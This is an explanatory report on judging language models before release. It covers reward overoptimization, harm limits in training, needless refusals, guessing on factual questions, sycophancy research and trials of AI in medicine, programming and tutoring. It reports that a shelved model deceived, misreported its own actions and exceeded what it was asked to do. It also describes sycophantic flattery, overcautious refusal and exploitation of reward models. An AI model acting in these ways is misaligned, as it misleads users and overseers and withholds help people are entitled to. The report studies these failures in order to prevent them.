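The healthy runs in the simulation kept improving, but real training curves may be much less regular, and a real run might level off. If a model's quality is constant and the errors in its test scores are independent, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of falling twice in a row. Over six tests, there is about a 50% chance of this happening at least once. Stopping a run that has levelled off does little harm, but it would also be easy to stop one that would have improved again later. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that the main missing evidence is a test on records of real training runs.

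A developer can still use the idea now, with precautions. The evaluation has to be independent of the reward model, because an AI judge that shares the reward model's bias toward long answers would not detect a decline. Confidence bounds can help separate a real decline from noise, and the chosen checkpoint still needs a final test on fresh prompts.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A single stopping point works less well when training combines several rewards, such as one for accuracy and another for tone. Each may stop tracking quality at a different time, so stopping for one can be too early or too late for the others. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead cap each reward at its "proxy point", the value beyond which raising the reward further makes the answers worse.

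To find these points, the researchers trained models on one reward at a time and regularly measured quality in another way. In the earlier example, the proxy point is 5.4, the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. Rewards that tend to rise together can shift each other's proxy points, so the researchers also fitted a surface to the results and looked for the best combination of reward scores, which differed from the points they had found separately.

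They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its starting version while bringing every reward to its proxy point. One version of the objective is

−KL divergence + sum over rewards of weight × (reward − proxy point)

The program adjusts each reward's weight during training. When a reward is below its proxy point, its weight rises and training pushes the reward up. When the reward is above that point, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. With a proxy point of 5.4, an average reward of 4 would increase the weight and an average of 6 would reduce it.

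In another version, each reward only has to be at least as high as its proxy point, and the weight can't fall below zero. That makes training simpler, but one reward may rise past its ceiling while the program is still raising another.

The method improved the evaluation scores in the researchers' tests, but the test setup was very different from a modern assistant. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers used other automatic measures of vocabulary and variety instead of human ratings.

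Finding proxy points also requires extra training runs, although Moskovitz and colleagues developed a way to find them within a single run. The points are specific to one reward model, so a developer who updates the reward model has to find them again. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a reward model built from a language model, which is closer to what developers use. Its researchers located the proxy point several times and used the most conservative result as the ceiling, accepting that training might stop short of the best answers.

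## Setting helpfulness alongside harmlessness and honesty

A model can reach its helpfulness threshold without exploiting any flaw in the reward and still be unfit for release. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on helpfulness preferences alone. It won 68% of comparisons with its starting model, well above a 60% threshold, but its share of harmless answers to harmful requests fell from 47% to 30%.

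The helpfulness test missed this because its prompts were mostly ordinary requests. Adding harmful requests could make the test worse if raters still judge only helpfulness. Suppose 5% of the prompts ask for help with something harmful, and the baseline model refuses them all while the new model complies with them all. If the two are equally good on everything else, the new model's win rate is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 100%, or 52.5%, which is 2.5 points higher than if it had also refused the harmful requests.

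### Two qualities in one reward model

Bai and colleagues measured how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For their harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn. The researchers trained reward models on 11 mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, ranging from only one kind to only the other, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture.

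Reward models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, which means they systematically scored the wrong answer higher. If someone asks for help with a bank robbery, a reward model trained only on helpfulness will tend to score a workable plan above a refusal. One trained only on harmlessness has learned to score refusals highly, and may do so even when the question is innocent.

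Mixing the data largely solved this problem for the larger models, whose average accuracy rose steeply once the mixture contained some of each kind and then changed little. Raising the weight given to errors on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10 during training cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, and so at learning which quality matters for each. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not reduce accuracy, so teaching a reward model two things does not always create a conflict.

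### Weights, minimums and limits

An accurate reward model still leaves the developer to decide how much harm, if any, a gain in helpfulness can offset. The simplest way to combine the qualities is a weighted sum:

total = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × harmlessness + w₃ × honesty

One way to choose between models is to compare a weighted average of their scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Another is to set a minimum score for each quality. These two rules can lead to different choices of model. In this invented example, each score is the percentage of answers that pass a test of that quality, and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

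| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 88 | 80 | 88.8 |
| Model B | 80 | 97 | 86 | 84.6 |
| Minimum required | 75 | 95 | 85 | none |

Model A has the higher weighted sum but fails two of the minimums, while Model B passes all three. With these weights, one point of helpfulness makes up for three points of harmlessness, and Model A would still score higher if its harmlessness score were only 70. The developer could choose weights that favour Model B, for example by giving helpfulness less than about 38% and splitting the rest equally between harmlessness and honesty. But another model could then make up for poor harmlessness with very high honesty.

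Minimums prevent such trades, but they have drawbacks. If the minimum for harmlessness is 95, a model that scores 94.9 fails however helpful it is, and every extra minimum makes it harder for a good model to pass on a limited sample of prompts. Minimums also can't rank the models that pass. A third rule therefore maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. When choosing among finished models, the developer rejects those that exceed the limit and picks the most helpful of the rest.

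### A harm limit during training

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built this third rule into fine-tuning. Their crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer ranks first for helpfulness and a refusal ranks first for harmlessness.

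Asking crowdworkers about helpfulness and safety separately made their answers more consistent. They agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The researchers trained a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model", C, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels give the cost a fixed zero, with unsafe answers meant to score above it and safe answers below. An ordinary reward has no such reference point, but a limit on cost can be absolute:

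maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d demands a safer model. (Some later papers, including *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), write the condition as average C ≤ d, so there a larger d is more lenient.) To train under this condition, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a standard tool for maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit:

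min over models, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−average R + λ × (average C + d)]

If the model exceeds the limit, the part in round brackets is positive, and a larger λ increases the penalty. If the model is below the limit, the best λ is zero and only the reward counts. In practice, the program adjusts λ between updates of the model, much as Moskovitz and colleagues' method adjusts the weights on its rewards. It raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

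So λ acts as a price for harm, in units of helpfulness. Suppose a model can answer a risky request in three ways, with these invented scores:

| Answer | R | C | R − λC at λ = 0.1 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything asked | 5 | 3 | 4.7 | 2 | −10 |
| Helps with the safe part | 4 | −1 | 4.1 | 5 | 9 |
| Refuses | 1 | −2 | 1.2 | 3 | 11 |

Training favours dangerous answers when the penalty for harm is too low and refusals when it is too high. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fixed the weight on the harm score in advance. Training with weights of 0.01 and 0.5 sacrificed harmlessness, and training with weights of 5, 10 and 100 sacrificed helpfulness. As judged by GPT-4, weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable λ. A fixed weight keeps rewarding lower harm scores after the model is safe enough, so training keeps pushing it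 towards refusals.

The researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. On their evaluation prompts, many of which they had written to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.45%. In human raters' comparisons, the final model also scored about 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness. But Alpaca-7B had plenty of room to improve on both qualities. In a model that is already good, further gains in one may come with larger losses in the other.

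Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning couldn't easily guarantee that, so they limited only the average cost. An acceptable average can hide a few seriously harmful answers among many safe ones. The cost model also makes mistakes, correctly classifying about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the third round. Developers therefore need a separate test that counts harmful answers.

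Later work has tried to strengthen the limit or make it easier to apply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets the limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost as the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters, so a developer could in principle change the balance without retraining.

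### A ceiling set by the prompts

In their May 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues argue that much of the conflict comes from the training prompts. If a prompt is simply a harmful request, the safe answers are mostly refusals, which are seldom helpful. Over 30% of the answers they sampled for such prompts got the lowest mark for helpfulness. Drawing 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 didn't produce better ones.

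When the researchers trained the model on these answers, combining helpfulness and safety data, it gave harmless answers to more than 99% of harmful requests. But its helpfulness win rate over its starting model stayed at 53% to 54%, however many answers they had sampled. When they trained on the two kinds of data one after the other, the win rate was below 50%.

Their method, MORA, finds the prompts that rarely get a helpful answer and rewrites them by having a language model merge each with a different kind of request. For example, a request for ways to break into a house might become a question from a tenants' group about how burglars get in and which locks would stop them. A good answer to the new prompt can be both safe and useful.

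The model being trained then answers several versions of each merged prompt many times. MORA keeps only versions that received both safe and unsafe answers, and picks the one with the widest gap between its most helpful safe answer and its least helpful unsafe one. Those two answers become a preference pair for DPO. The researchers made 5,856 of these examples and used them in place of the purely harmful prompts.

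| Training method, on mixed data | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA did best on both measures. The paper gives its average as 86.67%, although the two figures average 87.8%. In another experiment, the researchers added up to 5,000 merged prompts to a fixed set of safety data, and the win rate rose steadily to 73% while harmlessness stayed above 97%. This fits their explanation, but adding prompts also increased the total training data, which may account for part of the gain.

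The results show that better prompts can relieve the conflict in small models, but not that they eliminate it. A merged prompt is a different question from the original, and someone who plainly wants to burgle a house should still get a refusal. The harmlessness test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The general helpfulness test isn't designed to include innocent questions that sound dangerous, where a cautious model is most likely to go wrong.

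### Needless refusal

Refusing a reasonable request is a failure of helpfulness, even if training for harmlessness caused it. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

The researchers attributed the problem to their data. A model can score very well on harmful prompts by saying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Crowdworkers had also always picked the more harmful answer, so the models could learn what to avoid but had no examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. Such a reply might explain what is wrong with the request and try to talk the user out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The researchers also planned to have crowdworkers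 choose the best answer to harmful requests.

Recent measurements suggest that safety training can still reduce helpfulness. When Huang and colleagues trained their Llama 3 model on safety data alone, its share of harmless answers rose from 47% to 90%, but it won only 36% of helpfulness comparisons with its starting model. Needless refusals may explain part of that loss, though shorter or blander answers could have the same effect. They also found that over 30% of answers to safety prompts got the lowest helpfulness mark, but this isn't a rate of needless refusal, because many of those requests deserved a refusal.

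To measure needless refusal, a developer can collect harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?", and count how often the model refuses. Even a low rate matters, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 99% of those and 3% of the rest. It will refuse 99 harmful requests and 297 harmless ones, so three-quarters of its refusals are needless. An overall win rate would hardly show this. If the model would otherwise win 60% of comparisons and loses whenever it refuses, refusing 3% of ordinary requests only lowers its win rate to 58.2%. The developer therefore needs a limit on needless refusals as well as a limit on harm.

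### Guessing

A model that doesn't know a fact can admit it or guess. The guess often looks more helpful, especially to a rater who can't check it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses on when it doesn't know the answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

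In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models evidently don't have to guess as often as the GPT models do. But Carbon is more capable overall than Argon and guesses more, so progress on other tests doesn't necessarily lower the rate.

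The hallucination rate doesn't show how often users get a wrong answer, because that also depends on how much the model knows. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest is wrong on 5.9% of all questions. One that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest is wrong on 6.6%. A model could also reach a rate of zero by never answering anything. A limit on the hallucination rate therefore needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy.

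Many tests encourage guessing by counting only correct answers. Suppose two models can each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first guesses on the other 50 and gets ten right, while the second responds "I don't know" to them. The first scores 60 and the second 50, although the first has given 40 false answers. If the test deducts one point for each wrong answer, the first scores 20 and the second still scores 50.

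More generally, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an admission earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that has a probability p of being right gains on average by answering when

p − k × (1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty, k is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With k = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 3, more than 75%. The developer can base k on how much mistakes harm users. In the earlier example of a tenancy dispute, k is 9 because a wrong answer wastes three hours and a right one saves 20 minutes, so the model should be more than 90% sure before it answers.

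Comparisons between answers can reward guessing too. Suppose 20% of a model's guesses are right, and raters spot half of the wrong ones. If raters prefer an admission of ignorance to an answer they know is false, but prefer any other answer to an admission, a guess beats an admission in 60% of comparisons (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The model could pass a 55% win-rate threshold on these questions even though 80% of its answers are false.

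A weighted sum can penalise guessing too little to discourage it. In its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to factual accuracy and 5% to not hallucinating. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second despite a hallucination rate of 59%. If the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, cutting that rate to 11% would add only 2.4 points to the model's index score. Those weights are reasonable for an index of capability, but a developer who used them to decide on a release would let better coding make up for many false answers.

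### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release because of concerns from internal safety tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) described the deception as the model's failure to report accurately what it had done.

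Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks carried out without human help. Under a weighted sum of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, that improvement could have outweighed the model's faults. OpenAI's decision to cancel it, and its statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, fit better with a separate minimum standard for safety. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

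Both faults could have raised a helpfulness score. An agent that never stops to ask permission may finish more tasks, and a user who sees only its report will rate a false claim of success as highly as a true one. To detect these faults, a developer has to compare the agent's report with a log of its actions, and compare those actions with what the user authorised.

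## Whether user approval shows that users benefit

A false report of success can fool users as easily as raters. Raters judge a few thousand answers, while a released model answers millions of people who use it for their own purposes. The developer then has a lot of data on what users like, but much less on whether the answers helped them.

### What a developer can record

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at before a full release: thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The company collects these in A/B tests, which compare a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one. If users are assigned to versions at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the model and not from who is using it.

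Large companies can run such tests precisely enough to detect small changes. Suppose the thumbs-up share is 85% and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 86%. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 15,300 votes for each version. If users vote on 2% of answers, each version must give about 770,000 answers. This would have been a tiny part of ChatGPT's traffic in spring 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used it each week.

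Even a precise count of votes can measure satisfaction poorly, because most users don't vote. Suppose 90% of users are pleased with an answer, and 2% of the pleased users and 4% of the others vote. Out of 10,000 answers, the developer gets 180 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, or 82% approval. If a warmer tone makes 3% of pleased users vote, approval rises to 87%, although the number of pleased users hasn't changed.

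Return visits are even harder to interpret. A user may come back because the first answer worked or because it didn't, and a user whose problem is solved may have no reason to return.

Approval data leave out people who have stopped using the model. If 800 of 1,000 users like a model and 150 of the other 200 leave, approval among those who remain rises from 80% to 94% with no change to the model. An A/B test can avoid this error by counting everyone assigned to each version, including those who left. It does little about users who rate a response before they know whether it helped, such as an applicant who liked a cover letter and has not heard back from the employer. The ratings also leave out the employer, who has to read the letter.

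### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

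The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the developer adds one new signal with 20% of the total weight, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the developer adds both, each with 20% of the total weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and its account includes no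 experiment that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the votes contributed to the problem.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

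The A/B test was a weak check partly because votes had helped train the model. Relying on it was much like judging a checkpoint by the reward model used to train it, except that the scores came from real users.

User feedback also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the launch, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

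OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behavioural issues such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality can now block a launch, as safety risks already could. The company committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Deception was one of the reasons it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

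In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the model's flattery, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help when users eventually discover whether an answer was good. A job applicant, for example, could report a rejection a month later. It will help less when users never find out, for example because the chatbot persuaded them that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.

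### How often chatbots take the user's side

Quarrels of this kind are the subject of the most thorough study of sycophancy so far. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek. They used three sets of prompts:

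- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from a newspaper-style columnist or a highly rated Reddit comment
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which the community had answered with yes
- 6,560 statements describing something potentially harmful the user had done or might do, such as lying about when they sent some documents

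For the first and third sets, an AI judge decided whether each answer explicitly affirmed the user's action, explicitly did not, or did neither. The researchers then left out the answers that did neither:

endorsement rate = answers that affirm / (answers that affirm + answers that do not)

The paper's main result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and the text of The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* both repeat the figure as a percentage, but a chart caption in the Decoder article gives each model's lead over humans in percentage points.

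Percentage points are the correct unit for the figure of 49. In the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, the eleven models' endorsement rates for the advice requests average 87.4%, and the human rate is 39.1%. The models' rate is 48 points higher, an increase of about 123%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user 51% of the time and the community never did, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. On the harmful statements, the models' rate was 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which is probably the source of the 49. If so, the calculation assumes that people would have affirmed none of the harmful actions, since the paper reports no human rate for them.

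The comparison on advice also depends on excluding neutral answers, which made up 57% to 86% of the answers, depending on the model, and 69% of the human ones. GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the user's action in 19% of all its answers and explicitly declined to in 2%, while the human advisers affirmed it in 12% and declined to in 19%. When neutral answers are included, Qwen and Mistral's smallest model affirmed users no more often than people did, and the clearest difference is that the models hardly ever told users they were wrong.

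The Reddit result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and random guessing would have sided with the user half the time. A rate of 51% could come from flattery or from poor judgement, and separating the two would require posts in which the community had found the user blameless. Models also varied widely around that average. According to The Decoder, Gemini sided with the user in only 18% of these cases and Qwen in 79%.

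The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already old. The rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the experiments with people will probably stay relevant for longer.

### What flattery does to users

In two experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts. In each, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read an AI-written answer that either sided with them or criticised them. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

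| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Of the participants who got the sycophantic answer, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of those who got the critical answer.

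Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted them more. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions. In their written reflections, similar shares of participants described the sycophantic AI (7%) and the critical AI (8%) as objective or unbiased.

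In the live chat, the sycophantic model's average quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the critical model's on a seven-point scale. The published margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random rating of the sycophantic model would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. A developer using a typical threshold, such as a 55% win rate, would therefore have chosen the sycophantic model.

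The experiments compared a flattering model with one instructed to disapprove, so some of the preference for flattery may be a dislike of being criticized. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The gap in ratings might be smaller between a flattering model and a tactful, balanced one. Without a neutral condition, the experiments also can't show how much of the difference in apologies came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite.

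It is also unclear whether the people in the live chat should have apologised, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side. The imagined conflicts are stronger evidence of harm because outsiders had agreed that the person was at fault, but participants had nothing at stake in them. All three experiments measured intentions immediately after a single exchange, and none checked later whether participants made up with anyone.

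Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. The Decoder describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found cases where the model undermined users' ability to make their own decisions. Users initially rated some of these conversations well. The article also reports a claim by former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin that models were deliberately trained to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

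### Medical advice

Medical decisions are easier to mark than whether someone should have apologised, which is partly a matter of opinion. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. They asked what kind of care each problem needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

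Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When given the cases directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing care and did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, equivalent to, for example, a success rate of 47% rather than 33%.

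The transcripts show that participants often gave the models incomplete information and failed to pick out the correct suggestions. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full description, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never supplied more. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly more accurate than the models' full lists.

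The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may explain part of the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants wrote short ones. List length can't explain the results on the level of care, where everyone chose one of five options.

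A rubric such as HealthBench's could detect a wrong answer in such a conversation, but not whether the user ignored a right one. Tests without human participants also failed to predict how well users did. Models scored above 80% on relevant medical exam questions in some cases where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different cases than people did. Developers who test for benefit with simulated users, as ImpactBench does, therefore need to check the simulation against people.

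Better medical knowledge alone would have changed little here, since the 2024 models' knowledge already covered the relevant conditions in almost every case. Their successors have more medical knowledge and may also be better at prompting users for the missing symptom, which would address the first loss.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Members of the public may be poor judges of medical advice, and a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives reason to doubt that professionals are better judges of help with their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the software projects in the study for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid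 the use of AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

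Usage data would also have misled a developer. The programmers could work without AI on any task where they expected it not to help, so their choice to use it reflected the same mistaken belief as their estimates.

The result applied to a few experts on large, mature projects that they knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues did not present it as a finding about AI in general. It was also soon out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second trial in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced the returning programmers' time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

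METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

Holding back tasks from a trial can hide most of a real benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a programmer's tasks and saves 5% on the rest, and all the tasks are equally long. The true saving is 20%. If the programmer holds back the tasks that AI helps with most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. The first trial may have had some of this bias too. In the forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

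METR (2026) also reports a May survey in which respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The original trial, which found a slowdown, was under way in March 2025. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey was about value rather than speed and involved different people. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

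### Two trials of AI tutors

Education offers a third kind of outcome, because a later test without the AI can measure what a student has learned. Two randomised trials published in 2026 measured this and had different results.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) studied 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature for about two lessons a week over eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. Scores in the Gemini classrooms rose 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

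Students who were already better at mathematics gained more, with the benefit growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation in starting score. The estimated gain is therefore about 0.45 for students who started one standard deviation above average, while those who started one below hardly benefited, with an estimated gain of about 0.06.

The trial tested the whole package of devices, pair work and planned lessons, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to Gemini. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so a difference in training can't explain the results. Some students were also missing from the tests. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, presumably those who took both tests.

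The second trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In remedial mathematics sessions, some students used Khan Academy's practice website and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while others had their usual lessons. Being assigned to Khan Academy raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

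That gain is about what earlier research would predict for the same website without an AI tutor. Students seldom used Khanmigo. In the second year, the average student had it available throughout their sessions, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A developer who measured adoption would have judged the tutor a success, since 96% of students had tried it at least once.

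How a developer reports such a trial also matters. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the same study's estimate of the effect of a full year of active participation. The study's smaller estimate includes students who left the remedial programme during the year, so it is the better guide to what a school would gain by adopting the programme for every student assigned to it.

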